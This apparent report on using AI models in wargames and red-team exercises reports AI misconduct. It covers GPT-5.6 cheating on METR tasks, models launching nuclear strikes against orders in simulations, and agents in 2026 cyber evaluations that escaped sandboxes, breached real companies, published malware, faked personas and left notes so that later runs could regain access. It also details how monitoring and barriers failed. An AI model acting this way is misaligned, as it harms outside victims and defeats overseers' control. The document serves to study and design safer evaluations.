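Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the first of three estimates put OpenAI's model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The third would have made the model look like an enormous advance. METR considers none of them robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

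Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a different flaw. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

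The best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. Until then, testers can publish all the estimates with the rate of cheating. A company that wants to know whether an agent will stay out of its payroll server may care more about that rate than about the time horizon. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers should publish that wording too.

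OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can still see how much the result depended on the scoring, because METR published the estimates its usual method would have left out.

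## What changes when a model plays the adversary

The model that METR tested worked alone, so its cheating spoiled a score but nobody had to respond to it. In a two-sided exercise, people plan around what the model does. If it behaves in ways no human opponent would, the sponsor may learn little about a real crisis from their decisions.

### Three ways to bring AI into an exercise

In some policy games, a person plays the AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, runs a tabletop exercise in which one participant speaks for the AI systems while others play governments and companies. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, participants lead states and technology firms, and the facilitators describe what the new systems do.

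Games like these can show how people bargain, hide information or hesitate when they believe a rival has a powerful system, but not what the system would do, because someone in the room invents its actions. A participant who expects AI to deceive its owners will play a deceitful one, and everyone else will respond to that.

A model can also play a human adversary, such as a foreign government. The human players then face an opponent that doesn't tire or follow a script. Whether they learn anything about the real government depends on how closely the model's behavior resembles that government's, which is hard to check.

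In the support-agent exercise, the model is the adversary and the sponsor wants to learn about the model itself, so it doesn't have to resemble anyone else. The finding is whatever the agent does with the payroll password.

The same event can therefore be good evidence in one exercise and poor evidence in another. If a model playing the Russian government orders a missile strike, analysts have learned something about the model and its instructions, but perhaps nothing about how the real government would act.

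### One game becomes a sample

Organisers can restart a model with no memory of the last game, which they can't do with a human opponent. They can also replay a game many times from the same decision. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, estimate that AI players can get through hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months for dozens.

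Organisers need these reruns because a model's choices vary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which models made different decisions when the researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran the same prompt again.

Suppose the company runs the support-agent exercise *n* times and the agent never opens the payroll server. It might still do so one day. If *p* is the true chance of a break-in on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the company sets its upper limit for *p* at the point where a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

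(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Rule of thumb (3/*n*) | Exact 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 per cent | 13.9 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent | 2.95 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 0.99 per cent |
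| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Twenty clean runs are limited evidence of safety, because an agent that breaks into payroll once in every eight runs would still have a 7 per cent chance of passing all 20. A company that wants to rule out a rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean runs.

The formula assumes that the adjudicator catches every failure. If she catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same, which is false if the agent keeps notes between runs or the developer updates the model partway through.

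Human defenders cause a further problem because they remember earlier runs, whereas organisers can reset the agent. After one break-in, the defenders will watch the payroll server. The company could hire new defenders for every run, but it would be cheaper to run the agent alone a few hundred times, find out how often it does something alarming, and then test defenders on a few of those cases.

Even 3,000 runs of one scenario provide little evidence about other scenarios. Suppose the company tests the agent 300 times on the same batch of 20 tickets, none of which contains a password, and sees no break-ins. The upper limit on the break-in rate for that batch is 1 per cent. But if one batch in ten at the real help desk contains a password, and the agent misuses it half the time, it will break in on 5 per cent of all batches. The company would do better to draw 300 different batches from its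 real tickets and run each one once. The limit would then apply to the agent's normal work, but still not to tickets that an attacker writes to mislead it.

More runs don't correct a model's bias either, which matters when the model stands in for people. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives readings that agree closely but are all wrong.

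### Do models escalate, or do the games make them?

Most experiments with models as wargame players have tested how readily the models escalate a crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for their nations in simulations involving invasions and cyberattacks. The researchers scored escalation over time to compare the models, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

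According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. These escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, so an organiser who watched only a few runs could easily have missed them.

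That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the same game. An American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advise the president. After their first move, a new AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills some of the militia's crew. The researchers simulated 80 games for each version of their set-up, and in each game a single model wrote the discussion among all six team members.

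The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, though this doesn't establish that the models and experts behaved alike. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets.

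Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. They changed the players' personalities, but even teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths" did not make significantly different choices. The game was a limited test of how a crisis develops, because the first move did not affect the options in the second.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) let a crisis run much longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

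At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, aimed at the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of them the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. The models could also choose from eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

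Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called the model cautious. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

League and Dawson expected similar results when they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear.

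They suggest that the game's objective, rather than the model's disposition, may cause the escalation. But they tried only three cases, with a few runs of each. After five runs without a nuclear war, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. Unlike Payne, they gave players no list of moves and, at first, no goal. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

It isn't even clear how far Payne assigned a goal. He says his code never spelled out what each state ultimately wanted. But the games had winners and losers, and in at least one scenario a player was told that "this opportunity may not come again". A model could reasonably read that as an instruction to attack.

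Other experiments also show that models respond strongly to how a game is worded. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland to test eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than the models Payne used. All eight escalated more often when the instructions primed them to think about coercion, and they escalated much less when the instructions stressed norms.

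Still, the game can't explain everything, since different models behaved differently in the same one. In Payne's scenario about a weakening alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini's game in the same scenario reached threats of strategic nuclear attack and ended in 16 turns. People also escalate as a crisis goes on. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human participants, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The people were somewhere in the middle of the models.

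The safest assumption for a facilitator is that the goal, the list of moves and the choice of model can each change the result. For example, a human player told to "resolve the dispute on your terms" understands that destroying both countries wouldn't count, but a model may treat that instruction as its only goal.

Models don't follow every instruction closely. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some of 12 newer models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in simulations. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a November 2025 experiment in which a game played entirely by AI produced a coherent story but had critical procedural failures. A model may pursue its goal vigorously but still break the game's rules, for example by moving a unit twice in one turn.

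### Whether such games say anything about people

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data on models, not people. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, and call it a "category error" to treat it as a search for the best move. Analysts learn from how players' professional habits, private beliefs and attitudes to risk affect a decision, and a game without people has none of these.

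It isn't surprising that models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to calm a war down. A model trained on those texts has many examples of escalation to draw on and few of de-escalation.

League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal more about models than about how people would fight. But they think models are worth studying in their own right, because governments may soon make strategic decisions with AI advice. NATO's definition of a wargame is limited to human players, and they would widen it to cover any decision-maker.

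The disagreement over the definition matters less than it seems. Panda and Reddie's objection is serious when a model stands in for a foreign leader, but it doesn't apply when the sponsor wants data on how the model itself behaves. If human players face a model, the game still produces data on those players, although they may be responding to an unrealistic opponent.

Experiments could help show what causes the escalation. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, in which researchers change only whether the game assigns a goal and whether the model picks from a list.

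| | The model picks from a list | The model writes its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model sets its own goal | Not yet tried in either study | League and Dawson's two peaceful cases |
| The game sets the goal | Closest to Payne's games | League and Dawson's nuclear case |

If the model escalates only in the bottom row, the assigned goal is probably responsible, and if it escalates only in the left column, the list probably is. Escalation in all four cells would suggest that the cause is in the model itself, such as its training. More than one of these explanations can be true. An assigned goal might start the escalation, while the training texts explain why the model chooses nuclear weapons instead of a better offer. To test that, researchers would need to compare differently trained models as well as different games.

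In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model will ever play a matrix game as a professional does. A model holds no grudge against the facilitator, doesn't forget things as people do, and draws on more information than any official could. These are good reasons to distrust a model as a copy of a human player. The Taiwan game gives her some support, since describing the players as pacifists or sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. But the claim that no model will ever play like a professional is much stronger, and results from 2024 models can't establish it.

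A training opponent can be useful without perfectly copying a real enemy. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) point out that officers who know how an exercise is built may learn to beat the exercise rather than an enemy. They want AI to provide adversaries that vary and adapt, with instructors still in charge. But officers could learn the model's habits instead, and instructors would need to know those habits to warn them.

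### A model plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran an exercise in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia and 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the organisers wanted to test the model, not the attachés.

The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. Over five turns, both sides received the same incomplete information. The attachés had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority, and if they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn. The model had to weigh Russia's priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation, and produce a single national decision. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but didn't rewrite it.

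The model was a difficult opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged film that made the boarding look like aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. Attachés and outside experts recognised the mixture of deniable actions and legal pretexts from Russia's real behaviour.

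They also thought this Russia was too reasonable. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never contacted another head of state privately and never did anything disproportionate. Wolfe suggests this was because the prompt penalised escalation and because models trained on a wide range of text may tend towards sensible, consensus-like answers. Payne's models, which had no such penalty, used nuclear weapons in almost every game. The studies used different models and scenarios, so the comparison proves little, but it is consistent with the instructions having a large effect.

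The experts judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible, but no human red team played the same scenario, so the game can't show whether the model was better or worse than a retired diplomat would have been. It also provides little evidence about newer models, since ChatGPT 4.0 was already old.

The model needs no breaks, and some attachés said its quick replies kept them under constant pressure. A real Russian government would need time to argue, and its orders would take time to reach the ships. Organisers who don't want to test how people cope with a faster opponent can delay the model's move for as long as a government would need.

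A support agent is fast in real use, so slowing it down would hide something the company needs to know. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and an adjudicator needs three minutes to rule on each, she would need an hour for every minute of play. She can't rule on everything as it happens, so software should log the actions and halt the run at a few prohibited ones, such as deleting a record. She can rule on the rest afterwards, when she can also see how the defenders responded.

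**The model's reasons may not explain its moves.** The Arctic prompt asked for a "Strategic Rationale" of two or three sentences each turn. There the model mostly described what a move would achieve and seldom said why it chose that move over another. The attachés found it hard to work out what Russia wanted, and working that out is a large part of managing a real crisis. The model once proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the UN, and nobody could see how it served any Russian aim.

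Wolfe recommends that the prompt ask which alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them. This would give evaluators more to examine, but a model can write persuasive reasons that had no influence on its choice. League and Dawson warn that models can reason inconsistently and misreport their reasoning. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board. The model most likely chose the invasion because it happened in history, even if it gave a military reason.

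Rerunning a turn is a better way to check a model's stated reason for a move than asking it to explain further. If the stated reason for an attack was a close deadline, the organisers can remove the deadline and replay the turn 50 times. If the model attacks just as often, the deadline wasn't the reason. Asking for more explanation only produces another account that needs the same kind of check.

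**The model makes confident factual errors.** It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty allows no such zone. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Human players also make mistakes, and a government may misquote a treaty on purpose, so the gamemaster should know whether a false claim is an error or a deliberate move. If he corrects the model, he should log the original move as he would a changed ruling, because he has played part of Russia's turn himself.

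### When the model recognises the exercise

Human players know that a wargame is a game, and the facilitator asks them to treat it as real. When a model is being tested, organisers often hope it will mistake the exercise for ordinary work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can therefore undermine the result. A model might behave better than usual because it is being observed, or worse because nothing is at stake. The 3/*n* limit would then apply only to its behaviour in tests.

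The wording of a game can reveal that the scenario is fictional. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game about a dispute over an invented resource, "oranium", in which one side can end the game with a nuclear launch and faces no retaliation. When asked simply whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. All nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

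This means that the models' launch rates apply to an academic game, though it doesn't show that the models would have refused in a real war or that they thought about being tested. Organisers face an awkward choice because a model may refuse to play without the label but take the matter less seriously with it. The language of the prompt mattered too, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

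For the support agent, the clues would be more ordinary, such as employee names like Test User 4, tickets that arrive exactly five minutes apart, or a payroll server with only three records. The organisers can run the same tickets with and without these clues. If the agent breaks into payroll in two of 100 runs with the clues and 15 of 100 without, the company should disregard the lower figure.

If the two figures are the same, the company still can't be sure that the agent took either version for real work, because both may contain a clue that they are tests which nobody noticed. Human defenders can help look for one, since they know what a normal morning on the network looks like. The copy of the network can be as realistic as the company likes, provided the agent can't reach the real one.

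### What the facilitator has to write down

Many faults in the Arctic game came from things the prompt left out. The prompt gave Putin's regime the greatest weight among Russia's institutions but didn't describe how Putin takes risks or responds to an insult. It included two Russian intelligence services but omitted the military one, which runs many of the country's most aggressive secret operations. A retired officer playing Russia would have remembered the military service without a briefing.

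| What a human opponent usually understands | What the facilitator should specify for a model |
|---|---|
| Winning isn't worth any price | The objective, what it may cost, and when to settle for less |
| Leaders have tempers, rivals and pride | Who decides, how much risk they accept, and what they would see as a humiliation |
| Orders arrive late and equipment breaks | Delays, shortages and the chance of failure, which the control cell applies |
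| A list of options isn't complete | Whether it may invent moves, offer concessions or do nothing |
| Other players need time | When it may act, and how much it may do in a turn |
| The game has limits | Which systems, people and information it may use, and what it must keep secret |

For the Arctic game, an objective might read: "Keep the platform in place for 30 days. Withdraw it if the alternative is open war with NATO, but only if you can present the withdrawal as your own decision." This gives the model a goal and a reason to stop, and gives evaluators a standard for judging its moves.

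The facilitator should check that each instruction has an effect. Wolfe reports that the prompt raised the defence ministry's weight by 0.1 if NATO used force, but this made no noticeable difference to Russia's behaviour. Similarly, "pacifists" and "sociopaths" did not differ significantly in the Taiwan game. Before anyone travels to the exercise, the organisers can play one turn 50 times with the description of the leader and 50 times without it. If the moves are much the same, they need to rewrite the description.

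A detailed brief also gives its author more influence over the result. If the author writes that the leader makes nuclear threats when humiliated, and the leader then makes one in the third turn, the threat reflects the author's theory of Russia. That may be fine for training, but it isn't independent evidence that the theory is correct, so the sponsor should receive the brief along with the findings.

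When the model is under test, the facilitator has to hold some instructions back. The company may want to know whether the support agent will leave payroll alone without being told. If the brief forbids the agent to use passwords it finds in tickets, the exercise tests only whether it obeys. The brief should contain only what the agent would receive in normal service. The facilitator should write a separate, dated list of everything else he expects a sensible employee to understand, and give it to the adjudicator before the first run.

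## Keeping an exercise within its limits

If the facilitator leaves a ban out of the brief to see how the agent behaves without it, the control cell has to protect the company's real payroll server another way. Before play, its staff write rules of engagement, which state who may attack what, by what means and at what times.

For the support agent, the rules might allow anything inside the copied network between nine and five. The staff also list what is out of bounds, such as the real payroll server, employees' private accounts and the outside firms that host the company's software. Nobody can foresee every system an agent might find, so the list should end with a rule that the agent may touch only what the rules explicitly allow.

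The staff mark simulated material so that anyone who finds a fake ticket or alert can recognise it. They find a contact at every organisation the exercise might affect, and give that person the dates and a number to call. They also name someone who can stop play without asking the sponsor, because the sponsor may badly want the result. That person needs a deputy and a tested way to cut the agent off, since they can't carry out a stop order if nobody knows which machines the agent is running on.

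### A test attack on the real warning screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The missiles came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was fake, so they began the procedures for a real one. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained what happened in a memo to President Carter, included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

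The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off during the alarm. The aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war also took off, without the president. The archive quotes Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, as saying that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from phoning the president when an aide rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

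Officers caught the error by checking the display against its sources. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown told Carter that the officers caught the error less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the moment the test data appeared.

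Software that was testing NORAD's computers inexplicably crossed into the regular display, according to the National Security Archive, which calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, so telling staff to be more careful with tapes would not have been enough. Brown reported a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

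Separating an exercise from live systems protects better than labelling it, but a label would have helped during those six minutes. An officer who sees "TEST" beside every missile doesn't have to check with a radar station whether the missiles are real.

NORAD applied this lesson after another false alarm, in June 1980. To check its communication lines, it had been sending other command posts a constant stream of messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that NORAD then gave the line checks a separate format with no missile numbers.

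Exercise labels can also disappear when people or programs pass material on. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* imagines one AI tool that summarises a fictional missile strike, a second that turns the summary into a briefing and a third that uses the briefing as background. The label disappears along the way, and an officer sees three consistent reports of one invented event. The article recommends deliberately removing a label to test whether anyone catches the mistake.

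Brown found the 1979 incident reassuring on the whole, since people had overruled a computer. But Scott Sagan, a professor at Stanford University, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or the two countries had been in a crisis. This is a good objection, because the officers' check worked only while the other sensors detected nothing.

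### Agents on real computers

In 2026 AI agents under test treated real computers as part of an exercise, the reverse of the mistake made in 1979, when people took simulated missiles for real ones. A human red-teamer who finds that his target belongs to someone outside the exercise will usually stop and call the organisers, because he knows what they intended even if they didn't write it down. An agent has only its brief and whatever it finds, and it may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks.

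Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was looking for a secret hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models, and itself believed, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, the models did have internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look.

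The false assurance made things worse by giving the models a reason to think everything they reached was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that the package was going to the real internet.

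However, mistaken belief doesn't explain everything. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked the same company in four runs, and each time it carried on after eventually recognising that the company was real. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, since it didn't set up the incidents as a comparison.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic found all the incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, and promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers.

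Other developers had the same trouble at Irregular. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026), citing OpenAI's own post, reports that an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose address happened to match the name of an invented target. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company, and Meta blamed a configuration error at the testing firm, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Irregular also lists Google as a customer, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced breaches by August.

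Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching name in Anthropic's case. It plans to improve its documentation and log monitoring and to share information faster, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Critics quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* wanted dates, the names of those responsible for each fix and a way to check the improvements. Irregular's postmortem examines only the name match in Anthropic's tests, so it doesn't show who noticed Meta's breach. Irregular also points out that someone may register a matching web address after designers choose a name. Designers could prevent that by registering the address themselves.

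### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI had a barrier between its agents and the internet. It assumed that the agents could fetch software only through an internal service, and that this service would not let them out. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network. According to OpenAI, the staff on call traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken control of the service, and they shut it down. The evaluations resumed two days later, and the agents found a new way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

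Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced that it had reported an attack by an AI agent to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating another alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and stopped the evaluation.

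OpenAI has since tightened its network controls. It also plans to monitor the models' written reasoning and to centralise its response to incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI had people who could have recommended a stop on 27 June, so naming someone for that role would not have been enough. They also needed a written condition for stopping. If the rule had been to end the run after any activity outside an agent's own test environment, staff would have had to justify continuing rather than stopping. Such a strict rule will sometimes stop a harmless run that organisers then have to restart, but they can't undo a break-in.

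The case also shows that a contact list cannot cover every company an agent might reach. But organisers can arrange contacts at the services agents use most, such as sites that host code, and can publish a phone number for anyone who traces an attack back to a test.

### An open connection in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and assumed that they wouldn't use the connection against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in July, and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

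AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, through general monitoring that was not designed for the evaluation. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a reason for each internet connection, and is introducing finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

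Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) went out of bounds. That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed those instructions.

Many of these agents were stuck before they went out of bounds. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe they had no permitted solution. OpenAI lists impossible tasks as one cause of its incident, and two of Anthropic's three incidents began when a model couldn't reach its simulated target. The control cell should therefore have somebody solve each task by the intended route before an agent tries it. This won't remove the danger, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

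Clearer limits would probably help too. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that trained models needed that instruction. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. Companies give human security testers the same kind of list when they hire them to attack real systems, so including one need not reveal the test, as organisers may fear.

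Instructions alone can't prevent every breach, however. After its incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure and found that the normal ChatGPT software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If the original rate were one run in ten, a hundredfold cut would still leave about three breaches in 3,000 runs.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A human controller can approve risky steps before they happen, watch the agent live, or review the records afterwards.

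Approval is the only one of these measures that can prevent the first harmful action, but it is slow. If the support agent takes 600 actions in a run and a controller spends 20 seconds on each, review adds three hours and 20 minutes. If she spends a minute on each of the ten riskiest actions instead, it adds only ten minutes. However, software has to pick those ten, and it may miss a harmful act that the agent has split into innocent-looking steps. If she reviews every action, she may not read the next request after approving 500 of them.

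A person monitoring a run live doesn't delay it, but if they need a minute to notice a problem and stop the agent, an agent that takes 20 actions a minute will take 20 more. One person can follow only a few agents, so organisers need software to alert them to problems. In cyber tests, alarms for hostile behaviour go off constantly because the agent's task is to attack something, a problem Irregular has complained about. An alarm for any contact with an address outside the permitted list would be easier to act on.

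Review comes too late for the first victim, though it can protect the next one. It is also expensive if breaches are rare. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of those runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers would have had to read about 39 per cent of the runs, or 55,000 transcripts, which would take about 4,600 hours at five minutes each. Software has to do the first search, as it did at AISI, where experts then analysed the results by hand.

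| Control | Delay to the run | Staff needed | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving risky steps | A minute or so for each step | Someone on duty throughout | Any harmful step the approver sees and recognises | Software may not send her the right steps |
| Watching live | None until she stops play | Many, if there are many agents | Harm that develops slowly | The agent acts while she decides |
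| Reviewing afterwards | None | Few if software searches first | Repeats in later runs | The first harm has already happened |
| Technical barrier | None, after time to build and test it | Few during play | Fast harm of the kinds it covers | Mistakes in the set-up, or a flaw the agent finds |

A technical barrier is necessary whenever an agent could do serious harm in less time than people need to notice, decide and stop it. AISI's staff reacted quickly, but an hour would have been too long for the package that Mythos 5 published, which 15 systems ran in the hour or so it was online. A barrier is also necessary for irreversible acts, such as leaking personal data. Approval can cover such acts if they are rare, but only if the software makes the agent wait for an answer.

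The support agent's copied network should therefore have no route to the real payroll server, whatever the agent's brief contains. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That is a reason to open specific connections, but organisers can often avoid even those by putting the necessary tools in the test environment beforehand.

People still have to check the barrier. Before play, a member of the control cell should try to reach an outside website from the agent's machine, and software should repeat the attempt during the run. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped reveal its problem sooner. Such a test might not have found the flaws in OpenAI's barrier, which nobody knew about. OpenAI therefore now wants several independent barriers, and somebody should treat any sign that one has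 failed as a reason to stop.

Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what its agents had left there. At OpenAI, agents in a later run used material left by earlier agents to regain control of the internal service. The person who stops play should therefore also have the authority to cancel passwords, delete accounts and warn outsiders, and should delay the next run until that is done.

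## When a model does the judging

Software can halt an agent that contacts a forbidden address, but it can't easily tell whether the agent's report to a customer was honest. Someone has to compare the report with the log. If the company runs the support-agent exercise 3,000 times and a person spends 12 minutes on each run, the reviews take 600 hours. A judge model, an AI system used as the adjudicator, can do this far more cheaply, but the company needs to know how far to trust its rulings.

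### What a judge model receives and returns

A judge model works only from what the organisers give it. For the payroll run, that would be the agent's brief, the company's policy, the log, the agent's final report and instructions on how to rule. The model returns a verdict or a score, usually with reasons and sometimes with a stated confidence. Unlike a human adjudicator, it can't ring an engineer to check whether the payroll server sends alerts. The log also contains text that the agent wrote, some of which could be meant to sway the judge.

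In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) matches the common ways of instructing a judge model to the methods of wargame umpires. A fixed scoring rule is rigid adjudication. If the rule counts any payroll login as a failure, for example, a program can apply it without a model. A rubric with limited discretion is semi-rigid. The judge might start every payroll login at a severity of three out of five, and move the score by one point if it gives a reason. Holistic grading is free adjudication, in which the judge reads the log and chooses a score itself.

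Many evaluations put a rubric in the prompt and ask the judge for a score. Epstein considers this closest to free adjudication, although it sounds semi-rigid. Such a rubric lists what the judge should consider, but the judge still picks the score.

### The same dice with different adjudicators

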